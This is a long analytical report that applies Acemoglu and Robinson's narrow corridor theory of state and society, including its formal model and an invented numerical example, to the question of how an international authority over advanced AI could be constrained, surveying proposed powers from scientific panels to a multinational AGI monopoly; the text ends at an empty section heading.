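# Can a global AI authority be kept in check without a world state? The narrow corridor theory above the nation

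## The narrow corridor theory and its assumption of a national state

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed the narrow corridor theory to explain how political liberty arises and why it is rare. *The Narrow Corridor* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) argues that people are free only where the state can enforce laws and society can control the state. Despotism follows if the state outgrows society, and people live with violence or under the rule of custom if society keeps the state weak. The theory is about nations, but an international body with power over the most capable AI systems would face a similar problem. It would have to be strong enough to bind governments and companies, while someone else would have to be strong enough to control it.

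Acemoglu and Robinson define liberty as the absence of dominance, a term they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person lives under dominance when somebody else could do them arbitrary harm, whether or not the harm ever comes. By this standard, even a kind ruler dominates people if nobody can stop the ruler from harming them.

Thomas Hobbes, writing during the English Civil War, called the state Leviathan after a biblical sea monster. He thought that only a common power, feared by all, could stop people from killing one another. Acemoglu and Robinson agree with much of this, citing a compilation of 27 stateless societies in which violence killed more than 500 people per 100,000, about a hundred times the current US homicide rate. But they reject his view that any sufficiently strong state will do. They name the problem of controlling such a state after Gilgamesh, the king in the Sumerian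 epic who built a splendid city and abused everyone in it. The gods create a double, Enkidu, to restrain him, but the two fight, become friends and start to conspire. Acemoglu and Robinson read this as a warning that checks and balances imposed from above can fail because the checker can join the ruler, and that a constitution is worth little unless an organised society is ready to defend it.

### Four kinds of Leviathan

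Lebanon has ministries and a seat at the United Nations, yet Acemoglu and Robinson class it as an Absent Leviathan, a country without an effective state. A 1943 pact divides the high offices among religious communities based on a 1932 census, the country's last. The communities provide the services that the state does not. Between the election of June 2009 and 2014, parliament met twenty-one times. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the state's weakness to the communities' fear of one another rather than to incompetence. Each community settles for a weak state because it fears that another would capture a capable one.

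*The Narrow Corridor* uses China as its example of the Despotic Leviathan, a state that can carry out its plans without giving society a say in them. It attributes repression to this lack of say. The book describes a commune where the grain harvest of autumn 1959 was 5.955 million kilos, less than the 6 million the Communist Party had decided to take. About a third of the inhabitants died within a year.

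A Paper Leviathan has the outward forms of a state and may behave despotically, but it lacks the capacity to do much. Acemoglu and Robinson (2016) use Colombia as their example in *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions*. Their later book explains that rulers tolerate this weakness because building real capacity risks mobilising society, which might loosen the rulers' hold on power.

The United States is Acemoglu and Robinson's example of the Shackled Leviathan, a capable state that society controls. In their account, the founders accepted this control under pressure. The Federalists, the group around James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, wanted a central government with tax revenue and an army, and less popular interference in politics. Their draft constitution of 1787 had no bill of rights. Several state conventions refused to ratify it without explicit protection for individuals, and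 Madison agreed to add it.

Societies without a state can avoid constant war. Among the Akan of what is now Ghana, village elders heard disputes in public and penalties followed custom. This worked well enough that a British official in the 1850s found the roads as safe as Europe's. But it limited people's freedom through what Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms, the customs that keep order by fixing everyone's place. People without a protector risked capture and slavery, so they attached themselves to a chief or a kin group and obeyed.

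In some societies the same kind of custom also stops a state from forming. The Tiv of Nigeria associated unusual power over others with witchcraft, and anyone who gained too much power risked being accused of it. After British administrators appointed chiefs over the Tiv, a religious movement turned such accusations on the chiefs in 1939 and stripped them of authority. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that customs of this type can only prevent power from concentrating, not control it once it has. The Tiv therefore had to choose between no state and an uncontrolled one, which made their suspicion of power reasonable.

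### The corridor and the Red Queen

Acemoglu and Robinson draw these outcomes on a plane. The horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning its ability to act together and to restrain hierarchy through norms or institutions. The vertical axis is the power of the state, including that of the elites who run it. Despotic states lie towards the upper left and absent ones towards the lower right, with the corridor running diagonally between them. Outside the corridor, each imbalance reinforces itself, because a despotic state weakens the society that might have checked it, and a society afraid of the state keeps weakening it. There is no corridor near the origin, where both are weak, and this is the Tiv's predicament. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) later presented a formal model of this competition between state and society.

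Movement inside the corridor depends on the Red Queen effect, in which state and society each have to keep building capacity because the other does. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's story, where Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can and stay under the same tree. The book's fullest illustration is Athens. In 594 BCE the magistrate Solon abolished debt bondage, which brought poorer Athenians back into the assembly, and set up officials to enforce the law. After a popular uprising in 508 BCE, Cleisthenes built a tax system and extended public services while opening the governing council to all male citizens over thirty. He also formalised ostracism, a vote by which citizens could banish a powerful man for ten years. They banished only fifteen people in 180 years, but one of them was Themistocles, the architect of the naval victory over Persia. The process was not orderly, and tyrants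 held power for part of the time between the two reformers. The effect can also fail if one side gets too far ahead or if the contest becomes a fight in which each side tries to destroy the other.

The most ambitious claim in the book is that shackles make a state more capable. In the diagram, the path inside the corridor climbs higher on the state axis than the despotic path does. The proposed mechanism is that people who believe they can control a state will cooperate with it, giving it honest information and letting it take on more tasks. As evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson cite the Chinese government's difficulties. Parents pay bribes for school places. In fifty court cases, officials convicted of corruption had sold an average of 41 posts each. Li Keqiang, before becoming premier, called the country's output figures unreliable. These examples show where a despotic state suffers from a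 lack of cooperation, but they don't show that China's state has less capacity overall, because the comparison lacks a common measure. If constraint does not build capacity, then shackling any authority makes it safer but weaker, and its founders have less reason to accept the shackles.

Placing even a single nation on the plane remains largely a matter of judgment. Songhori (2026) tried to measure this in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, having four AI models score twelve countries, decade by decade, from 0 to 10 on each axis. Most countries landed in the expected region, but Zambia, which Songhori had labelled a Paper Leviathan in advance, landed inside the corridor. Paper and Absent Leviathans shared one region of the plane, because they differ in legal form but hardly at all in power. For most countries, changes in the state scores bore little relation to changes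 in a V-Dem measure built from expert judgments, though that measure covers only control of territory. Songhori also reports that India falls where the book places it, as a Shackled Leviathan, but Acemoglu and Robinson describe an Indian state that lacks capacity and escapes accountability because caste divides society.

### What society's power consists of

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a society's power includes institutional means, such as votes and assemblies, as well as protests, petitions, revolts and pressure through associations or the press. Protest alone is unpredictable because any individual can stay at home and let others take the risk, which economists call the collective action problem. Institutions make joint action more regular, but they stay effective only if people will act outside them when a ruler ignores the rules. The British suffragettes had no vote, so they organised,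 broke the law, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike.

A state needs revenue from its people. It also needs basic information about who lives where and what they own, which the political scientist James Scott called legibility. People who distrust a state can refuse to provide either.

Yet a society strong enough to block its government may still be too divided to control it. Each of Lebanon's communities can veto almost anything, so nobody can make the state act. When rubbish piled up in Beirut in 2015, a protest movement called YouStink formed across sectarian lines, but its members were immediately accused of working for one sect or another.

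### What the theory takes from the nation

Acemoglu and Robinson's definitions and cases suggest at least five conditions that a national setting supplies: one territory, one centre of coercion, one population that can mobilise against it, taxation, and limited exit. They do not list these conditions themselves.

The first two come almost directly from the sociologist Michael Mann's definition of a state, which Acemoglu and Robinson cited in 2016 as typical of the literature. Mann defines a state as a set of institutions and personnel at the centre of a demarcated territory, with a monopoly of binding rules backed by a monopoly of physical force. Such a state gives society a single target, so protesters know which capital to march on, and a concession won there applies across the country.

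A population that can mobilise is harder to obtain than a territory. Cleisthenes had to break up the old Athenian tribes and register citizens by district before they could act together. Americans of the 1780s had just fought a war together. Both peoples also had common assemblies or legislatures where they could press their demands.

Taxation ties state and society together. A government that depends on taxing its people must count them, reach them and to some degree satisfy them, and they can refuse to pay. Exit loosens that tie. Some five million people fled Syria after its 2011 uprising turned into civil war, which may have saved them but did not restrain the regime. The diagram of the corridor has no axis for leaving. The contest it depicts makes sense for people who mostly have to live with whichever state they get and so have a reason to fight over it.

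The American founding comes closest to the international case, since thirteen existing governments had to decide how much power to give a new central government. State conventions won protections for individuals by using their right to refuse. But the comparison is awkward because the new government governed people and not just states. It could tax and raise an army, and it soon marched that army against a tax revolt. The comparison is also awkward because the states, as Acemoglu and Robinson describe, both defended liberty and denied it. Southern elites insisted on states' rights in order to protect slavery, and the Bill of Rights bound only the federal government. Governments that restrain a higher authority may therefore do so on behalf of their people or to protect their own power over them.

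### Artificial general intelligence and the two ways out

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) have already applied the narrow corridor theory to AI at the national level. They ask how free societies would be affected by artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that matches or exceeds the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They treat the corridor as a balance that technology can upset. According to one study they cite, factory employment strengthened the people against autocrats by making mass mobilisation more likely and harder to suppress, but a different technology could weaken them.

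One way out of the corridor leads to a despotic state. AI can watch camera feeds without pause and sift records at a scale no human staff could manage, so enforcement becomes cheap and nearly complete. Bullock and colleagues cite a case from 2022, when the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police had overlooked the habit in people, but every instance was visible in software. Many laws depend on similar leniency, and a state that enforced them all to the letter would be oppressive even without new laws. Inside government, AI agents could replace officials who now exercise judgment, which might leave very few people making decisions.

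A society can also leave the corridor in the other direction, toward an absent state. If individuals, companies and criminal groups adopt capable AI faster than governments do, they can hide their finances, invent identities and generate more activity than any agency can follow. New organisations built around thousands of AI agents might outperform public bodies. The state would first lose control and then lose its legitimacy.

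Bullock and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and do not estimate which route is more likely. The two could also operate together, with a government that sees everything its ordinary citizens do but very little of what the best-equipped groups do. Their remedies include privacy technology, human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. All concern governments and their own societies. Bullock and colleagues mention the world beyond the state only in passing, as geopolitical competition that adds to the strain and international norm-setting that might accompany local experiments. Yet software and the firms that sell it cross borders easily, so a single government may be unable to close the second route. That is one argument for an international regulator, but such a regulator could itself become despotic.

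### Two roles without a nation

A world state would be a single global government with a monopoly of legitimate force and direct authority over individuals, in effect Mann's definition of a state with the whole planet as its territory. An international AI authority would be a much smaller body, created by states and given some power to set, verify or enforce rules on advanced AI across borders. Current proposals differ widely in how much power they would grant it. Such an authority could exist while every member kept its own army, police and tax office.

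No published work appears to apply the corridor to a global AI authority, so doing this would extend the theory without the historical support that Acemoglu and Robinson assemble for nations. It would require deciding what counts as the power of the Leviathan in an international regulator without an army or a tax base of its own, and who plays the part of society. The authority would deal mainly with governments and AI companies, while the people whose liberty is at stake would mostly feel its decisions indirectly, through a national law or a product they can no longer buy. The candidates for constraining the authority are the member states, the courts and treaty bodies that states set up, and the campaigns and professional networks that organise across borders.

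## The formal model and the conditions for applying it above the state

The historical account of the narrow corridor theory leaves open how close in power the two sides have to be and why either would build more power. Acemoglu and Robinson addressed both questions in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* with a mathematical model of a contest between two players. Its assumptions are explicit, so we can ask whether an international AI authority and the actors constraining it would satisfy each one.

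### Two players and a contest

The model has two players, society and the elite, meaning whoever controls the state. Society's capacity, x, is its ability to organise and act together. The state's capacity, s, is its ability to tax, administer and enforce. Both run from 0 to 1. Each player chooses how much to invest in its own capacity, which wears away at a constant rate δ. Capacity can raise a country's output, and it helps a player win the contest over who gets that output. The basic version fixes output at 1, so only the contest drives the results.

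The winner takes everything, and the elite wins if s is at least x plus a random term, which covers whatever nobody can foresee about a conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that this term clusters symmetrically around zero, so its density, h, has a single peak where x and s are equal and falls as they move apart. Extra capacity raises the chance of winning at the same rate, h(x − s), for both players. A small addition can therefore easily decide the contest when the players are level, but it rarely makes a difference to either when one is far ahead.

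Investment costs more the faster a player builds. When a player's level is below a threshold γ, each unit of investment also costs an extra amount equal to the shortfall. This surcharge represents the expense of getting started. Britain, for example, could not run an excise tax until it had trained, paid and supervised collectors across the country, but extending the system afterwards was cheaper. Popular movements face similar start-up costs because they need associations and ways of settling internal disputes.

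Each player invests up to the point where the marginal cost equals the gain in its chance of winning. In continuous time, and away from the limits of 0 and 1, the two capacities then change as follows:

dx/dt = max{(c′ₓ)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

ds/dt = max{(c′ₛ)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

Here c′ is the marginal cost of investment, and (c′)⁻¹ converts a marginal gain into the amount of investment it justifies. For society, this gain is the benefit of extra capacity, minus the surcharge if society is below its threshold. If the result is negative, society invests nothing. Society's growth is its investment minus depreciation.

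### Three outcomes

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that this system has exactly three stable equilibria, meaning points to which it returns after a small disturbance. In the inclusive state, which is the book's Shackled Leviathan, both capacities reach 1. In the despotic state, society's capacity is 0 and the state's settles between its threshold and 1. In the weak state, which corresponds to the Absent Leviathan, the state's capacity is 0 and society's settles between its threshold and 1. Which equilibrium a country reaches depends on its initial capacities.

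A state facing a strong society therefore ends up with more capacity than one that has crushed its society. The book explains this by cooperation, since people give more to a state they can control, while the formal model explains it by competition. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the result to the discouragement effect in contest theory. A player who is far behind stops investing because more effort would hardly change the odds. The leader then faces no competition and invests less too.

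High capacity does not by itself make an outcome good, however. In the basic version of the model, output is fixed, so the extra capacity in the balanced outcome benefits nobody, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in a note. Gains appear only when they let capacity raise output, a change that preserves the three outcomes. The model also has no variable for liberty, and even at full balance the elite wins half of the contests.

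The book describes four kinds of Leviathan, but the model has only three equilibria. In the lecture notes *Weak States and State Building*, Acemoglu (2026) reconciles the two by placing the Paper and Despotic Leviathans at the same equilibrium. Society has given up in both cases, and the strength of the state depends on how much its capacity adds to output, so an elite that gains little from a capable state builds a weak one. By this reasoning, an international authority that nobody checks could still be ineffective.

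The evidence that constrained states are more capable comes mainly from comparing tax revenue in Switzerland and Prussia. Prussia collected about 5% of national income in 1860. The Swiss central government collected only around 1.8% in the years after 1860, but the country's self-governing cantons had their own taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson found no figures for cantonal revenue in that period, so they reasoned from later data, such as figures from 1965, when local income taxes brought in more than eleven times as much as federal ones. They put total Swiss revenue in 1860 at about 10% of income, twice the Prussian level. This estimate is uncertain because it projects a ratio so far back. A ranking by military reach might also be different, since Prussia's recruitment rolls after 1733 included at least a quarter of its male population.

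### An illustration with numbers

The example below is this report's own, not Acemoglu and Robinson's. Its numbers are invented but satisfy all the assumptions of the basic model. Let s be the capacity of an international authority and x the capacity of the side constraining it. The density h is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. The marginal cost of investing an amount i is 0.20 + i for the authority and 0.21 + i for the constraining side. Both thresholds are 0.3 and depreciation is 0.1.

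With these values h is about 1.00 when the two sides are level, so an extra 0.01 of capacity raises a player's chance of winning by about one percentage point. At a gap of 0.6 the same addition raises that chance by only a third of a percentage point, and the weaker side wins about 7% of the time. The stable equilibria, written as (x, s), are (1, 1), about (0, 0.62) and about (0.61, 0).

| Starting point (x, s) | Initial growth of x | Initial growth of s | Long-run outcome |
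|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | +0.01 | −0.10 | Weak: (0.61, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5) | +0.57 | +0.58 | Balanced: (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 0.3) | +0.37 | +0.58 | Balanced: (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 0.7) | −0.10 | +0.02 | Despotic: (0, 0.62) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | +0.66 | +0.67 | Balanced: (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 0.6) | −0.05 | +0.16 | Despotic: (0, 0.62) |

Suppose governments respond to a crisis by adding 0.4 to the authority's capacity. An authority that starts at (0.7, 0.1) would otherwise become irrelevant, because the constraining side is so far ahead that the authority has no reason to invest. The addition moves it to (0.7, 0.5), where both sides grow. But an authority at (0.1, 0.3) was already heading for balance, and the same addition moves it to (0.1, 0.7), where the constraining side gives up. The authority's capacity then falls from 0.7 to 0.62, well below the 1 it would have reached without help.

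The last two rows show the effect of dividing the constraining side. With the authority at 0.6 and the constraining side at 0.5, both grow. Now suppose the constraining side has the same total of 0.5, but it is spread over several governments, courts and campaigns, and only 0.1 of it is coordinated. If only coordinated capacity counts in a contest, the constraining side shrinks while the authority keeps growing. It would need about 0.12 of coordinated capacity to hold steady even for a moment, and more to recover, because the authority is still growing.

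### Why the same shock can help or harm

Acemoglu and Robinson conclude more generally that the effect of a change in either side's capacity depends on which region a country leaves and which it enters. They use this to explain why scholars have found so many exceptions to the idea, associated with the sociologist Charles Tilly, that war builds states. Their three cases are Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro.

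The Swiss cantons guarded their independence, but the threat of Habsburg rule encouraged them to accept common institutions. Prussia merged in 1618 with Brandenburg, a territory whose assemblies, the Estates, had to consent to taxes. The Thirty Years War devastated the combined state. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, obtained 530,000 thalers over six years from Brandenburg's Estates, along with the right to collect the money himself. He used that right to start building a bureaucracy, and he later taxed without consent. By 1659 the Estates had confined themselves to local issues. In Montenegro, long warfare with the Ottomans did not make the clans accept a state. Several revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

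These histories fit the model but are a weak test of it, because nobody can measure x and s for 1600 and the eventual outcome is one of the main clues to where each country started. The numerical histories Songhori obtained from AI models are at least consistent with the idea that jumps in state power are dangerous. In each of the twelve countries, the largest move in a single decade was an institutional rupture that raised the state's score. The revolutions in China and Iran briefly strengthened society, but the new states then demobilised the people who had brought them to power.

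A crisis involving AI might likewise rescue a weak authority or overwhelm checks that had only begun to form. Nobody could tell which without knowing how strong the checks already were.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The players in the basic model are short-sighted: each represents one generation and ignores what its investment will do for the next. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve a version in which players look ahead, and there the three outcomes survive only if the players are impatient enough. If they are patient enough, the balanced outcome is the only stable one, because a side that has fallen to zero will accept losses while it rebuilds past its threshold. In their numerical example, the short-sighted result carries over at discount rates above 100, a thousand times the rate of depreciation. People with such a discount rate care about almost nothing beyond the present. Acemoglu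 and Robinson defend impatience on the grounds that ruling families die out and states are conquered. Governments that face elections every few years have a different reason to be impatient, but it is hard to say whether they are anywhere near this impatient.

In the basic model, two evenly matched sides grow towards balance even if both start close to zero. This conflicts with the book's diagram, which has no corridor near the origin, so Acemoglu and Robinson add a version that assumes a side's surcharge depends on its strength relative to its opponent's. When both are weak, any small lead then makes further building easier for the leader and harder for the other, so the gap widens until one side has nothing. The two sides can reach balance only after both have passed a certain level.

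Other formal models of the corridor give different results. *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction* (Kavadar, Demirci and Isik, 2026) uses equations that biologists developed for competing species. Each side's strength slows the other's growth, and the two settle at a single equilibrium where both survive. The permitted parameter values rule out despotism. The state's capacity at this equilibrium is (1 − a)/(1 − ab), where a is the drag that society exerts on the state and b is the drag that the state exerts on society. For one simulated pair of values, a = 0.48 and b = 0.55, the capacity is about 0.71, compared with 1 for a state with no society opposing it. Constraint therefore makes the state weaker in this model, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and Robinson found.

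*The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (Salishev, 2025) starts from equations for attrition between two armies. With the two sides' combined strength held constant, the ratio between them, y, changes at the rate αy² − β. The coefficients α and β measure how much damage each side's strength does to the other. If both are positive, as in war, one side disappears within a finite time. A stable balance with both sides present exists only if both coefficients are negative, meaning each side's strength adds to the other's. Salishev also finds that when the coefficients fluctuate, the balance lasts only if something keeps pushing them away from the dangerous values.

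The three models disagree about how one side's growth affects the other. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the effect depends on the gap between them, because a player invests more when a weaker rival catches up and less when a stronger one pulls away. In Kavadar and colleagues' model, one side's growth always holds the other back. Salishev's balance is stable only if each side's growth helps the other. Each assumption is defensible for some relationships, but none comes from evidence about international organisations, so the claim that constraints would make an AI authority more capable cannot rest on the mathematics.

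### Five conditions for using the model internationally

Acemoglu and Robinson do not discuss applying the model above the state. But its assumptions imply at least five conditions that an AI authority and its constraining side would have to meet:

- There are two distinct sides, and each can act as one.
- Both compete for the same prize.
- Each can accumulate capacity over time.
- Competition leads them to invest more instead of giving up.
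- Both have enough capacity to be past their thresholds.

The model requires **two distinct sides**. The elite decides how much to invest in the state, and society decides how much to invest in itself. An international authority usually couldn't decide how much to invest in its own power, because member states would set its budget and mandate. The same governments are also the most obvious candidates to constrain it. If one government both pays for the inspectors and wants to limit them, x and s are no longer separate choices by separate players. This requirement looks like one of the most doubtful conditions.

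Acting as one is difficult even within a country. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of the book, argues that "state" and "society" should each be broken down further, because interactions within them matter as well as those between them. An authority's opponents would be more varied still, and the worked example suggests how damaging that could be. The Swiss case is an encouraging precedent, though. The charter of 1291 committed three cantons to come to one another's aid and gave them a way to resolve disputes. They could invoke it to raise a joint army, and they defeated the Habsburgs in 1315. Acemoglu and Robinson count this as the power of society, even though the parties were small polities with their own assemblies. Separate governments can thus serve as the constraining side if they have a standing agreement to act together. However, the cantons had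 a common enemy nearby, which governments facing an AI regulator might not have.

**A common prize.** The model's two players want the same output, and whatever one gets, the other loses. They do not have to fight over it. In a more detailed version, the state sets a tax just low enough that producers prefer paying to resisting, so the division reflects each side's odds of winning a fight. For an AI authority, the prize would presumably be control over the rules for advanced AI and over who bears their cost. But those who might constrain the authority want different things. A government with a large AI industry may want to keep inspectors out, a government without one may want access to the technology, and a campaign group may want stricter rules than either. If one of them grows stronger, the others may have no reason to welcome it, and the authority may bargain with each in turn. A common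 prize is therefore doubtful for the constraining side as a whole, but more plausible in narrower disputes, such as how inspectors may use confidential information.

**Accumulation.** Both sides could probably build lasting capacity. An authority can train inspectors, collect data and set precedents, while those constraining it can acquire technical knowledge, rights of appeal and experience of working together. In the model, capacity never falls faster than the rate of depreciation, but an authority that lost a major contributor could lose much of its capacity within a single budget cycle. A campaign can also end when the foundation funding it changes its priorities. The condition looks achievable, but meeting it would depend on how the authority and its critics are funded.

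The model, like the book's diagram, leaves no room for exit, but an actor facing an international authority can often leave, or stay and quietly ignore the rules. Acemoglu's lecture notes contain a separate model that allows for something like this. Citizens can hide their output from a ruler at some cost, which limits how much the ruler can tax. If hiding is very hard, taxes are high and citizens produce less. If it is very easy, the ruler expects too little revenue to make public goods worth providing. Output is highest somewhere in between. Exit therefore constrains a ruler even when nobody has built the capacity to fight, but too much of it leaves the state weak.

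Exit is a poor substitute for the Red Queen effect. If powerful states respond to a stronger authority by leaving, the authority becomes weaker and the remaining states gain no new means of controlling it. Too wide a gap between the two sides might also discourage one of them from competing, and advanced AI could widen that gap suddenly. This condition is open to doubt, and the record of existing international bodies is a better test of it than theory.

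**Capacity above the thresholds.** A new authority would begin with few staff and little experience, and the bodies meant to check it might not yet exist. In the basic model, this weak start would be tolerable as long as the authority and its checks were evenly matched. In the version where costs depend on relative strength, whichever side got ahead early would tend to stay ahead, so the outcome could depend on the order in which governments build the two. An authority that receives strong powers at once, with courts and rights of appeal added later, resembles the start at (0.1, 0.7) in the worked example. One that has to get past a long list of vetoes before it has any inspectors is closer to (0.7, 0.1).

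No one has measured where such thresholds lie for an international body. On the scale Songhori used for countries, the highest score for state power goes to a state with overwhelming penetration of society. An AI authority that dealt only with governments and a few companies would score low on that scale, even if those companies could not release a model without its approval.

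## What would count as the Leviathan: the powers of an international AI authority

A body that could stop a company from releasing an AI model would have real power even without an army, territory or taxes. Whether it would count as a Leviathan depends on the definition. Acemoglu and Robinson classify states more by results than by form, so they call Lebanon an Absent Leviathan despite its ministries. We can judge an international authority the same way, by what it may decide and whether anyone carries out its decisions.

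### Commanding and carrying out

Michael Mann, whose definition of the state Acemoglu and Robinson cite, separated these two abilities in a 1984 essay. He defined despotic power as what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society, and infrastructural power as a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. An ancient emperor could have any courtier killed but had little control over distant villages. A modern elected government has to bargain over most of what it does, yet it can tax nearly every worker's wages.

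International bodies tend to have more authority to give orders than capacity to carry them out. The UN Security Council can order all member states to impose sanctions on a country, but it has no customs officers of its own, so it relies on national officers to search the cargo.

An AI authority might need less reach than most authorities. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors have something large to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far beyond human ability. An AI authority could learn much of what it needs from chip factories and big data centres, whereas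 a tax office must deal with millions of households. Inspection would get harder as algorithms improved, because developers could then reach the same capability with fewer chips and in more places.

### Delegation and pooling

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) offers a way to measure the command side. States delegate authority when they hand tasks to an independent staff or court, and they pool it when they agree to be bound by collective votes they may lose. An organisation can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, its secretariat might draft every proposal while each government keeps a veto, or governments might decide by majority vote but let only governments make proposals.

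Hooghe and colleagues score an organisation's decision-making by asking who sets the agenda, who takes the final decision, whether it binds the members, whether states must still ratify it, and how the organisation settles disputes. They ask these questions in six areas: policy, constitutional reform, the budget, financial compliance, the admission of members and their suspension. Their data cover 76 major organisations between 1950 and 2010.

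They explain the results partly by convenience. States delegate more to an organisation's independent staff as it takes on more tasks, because the staff can set the agenda, supply information and settle disputes. States pool authority by giving up vetoes as membership grows, because each additional veto makes deadlock more likely. If they are right, an AI pact between the United States, China and a few chip-making countries could make decisions unanimously, but a UN agency with more than 190 members probably could not.

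Hooghe and colleagues also argue that governments accept an open-ended contract, one that leaves many later decisions to the organisation, mainly when their peoples see themselves as a community with shared norms. States with little in common prefer a narrow contract that spells out what the organisation may do. But a treaty that fixed its technical limits in advance would soon be out of date, so an AI authority would need discretion to change them. The states whose consent matters most are rivals, and on this theory they are the least likely to grant that discretion. The theory may not hold for AI, since it rests on one historical period, the order after 1945, which Hooghe and colleagues treat as a single case sustained by American dominance and the absence of world war.

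Their scores also leave out how well an organisation carries out its decisions, which they treat as a separate question. An AI authority could therefore score high on delegation and pooling even if data centres ignored it. It would then be a Paper Leviathan, so the scores have to be read alongside an account of who enforces the rules.

### A ladder of powers

Proposals for an international AI body differ mainly in how much they would let it decide. The powers they would give it, ranked roughly from least to most, are publishing science, setting standards, inspecting, licensing training runs or chips, imposing penalties, and running the only permitted frontier project. This ranking extends the narrow corridor theory, and neither Acemoglu and Robinson nor Hooghe and colleagues use it. A real body could also have a higher power without a lower one. For example, it could penalise countries using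 evidence from national spy agencies, without inspecting them itself.

The UN already has a body with the lowest level of power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. It warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel doesn't need enforcement powers to publish a report, but it cannot compel anyone to supply information, and this limits its power more than the lack of sanctions does. If it relies on what companies choose to reveal, it may learn of a dangerous system late.

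On the second rung, a body writes common rules, such as how to test a model or report an accident, and national regulators apply them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Security Council in September for common standards on measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Countries that buy AI could also put pressure on its makers. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should have to accept safety principles before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants any sale to include a "kill switch" that lets the buying country cut off a model in an emergency. A large market could impose such terms alone, but Barbados would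 probably need to bargain together with other buyers, since a company could more easily lose its business than accept the condition.

Most proposals for inspection take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's board can report a breach to the Security Council, but it has few means of punishing one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a comparable agency for AI, which the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing would set up by treaty. At first, holders of large amounts of computing power would report their usage to a national agency and to an office of the international one. Later, the hardware would send this data directly to that office.

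The second step would give the agency a different kind of power. An agency that gets its figures from the people it oversees knows only what they pass on. If the chips send it data without anyone's help, the agency gains some infrastructural power of its own inside countries whose police it does not control, although knowing about a training run would not enable it to stop the run.

**Licensing** means that a developer needs permission before it trains a model or uses certain chips. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for licensing of frontier AI at the Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). National governments could issue such licences without any world body. *Keep the Future Human* goes further and proposes that an international agency agree limits on computation with the signatories, which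 would then have legal force in each of their countries. The agency could also lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms.

In Hooghe and colleagues' terms, the power to lower the limit is a considerable delegation. It is less clear whether the proposal involves pooling. If "discussion" means that every signatory has to consent, one large AI power could keep the limit as high as it liked, but if a majority can decide, that power might never sign.

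The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets two thresholds for the total computation used in training. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Members would locate existing AI chips, track newly made ones and monitor how owners use them, starting with whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The draft also restricts research on algorithms and on anything else that would undermine the regime. Compliance would be checked partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

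These research controls would bring the authority much closer to individuals than counting chips would. A chip inspector deals with a company that owns a building full of equipment, while someone checking for forbidden research has to find out what scientists are working on and perhaps what they have told one another. Even if a national government conducted the interviews, the scientists would feel the authority's power much as citizens feel a state's. There is a reason for these controls, since limits on chips would be of little use once better algorithms had made small numbers of chips sufficient. But the more effective the treaty was meant to be, the more it would need something like a society's protection against the state.

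The same draft relies on sanctions and visa bans for its **penalties**, while *Keep the Future Human* relies on export controls that would deny high-end hardware to countries outside the agreement. Members would also receive technical help. Governments, not the authority, would refuse the visas or stop the shipments. An authority that could itself fine companies or withdraw their chips would be much stronger, but it would need a treaty that made its orders enforceable in national courts.

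At the top of the ladder is a joint project with a global monopoly on developing advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in 2023, called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else. The proposal leaves open whether governments would agree to this and what laws they would need. MAGIC belongs on the top rung because of its monopoly; a joint laboratory that merely competed with private companies would have no authority over them. MAGIC would also possess the most capable systems itself, so it might eventually no longer need its members' help.

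### What governments had agreed by December 2026

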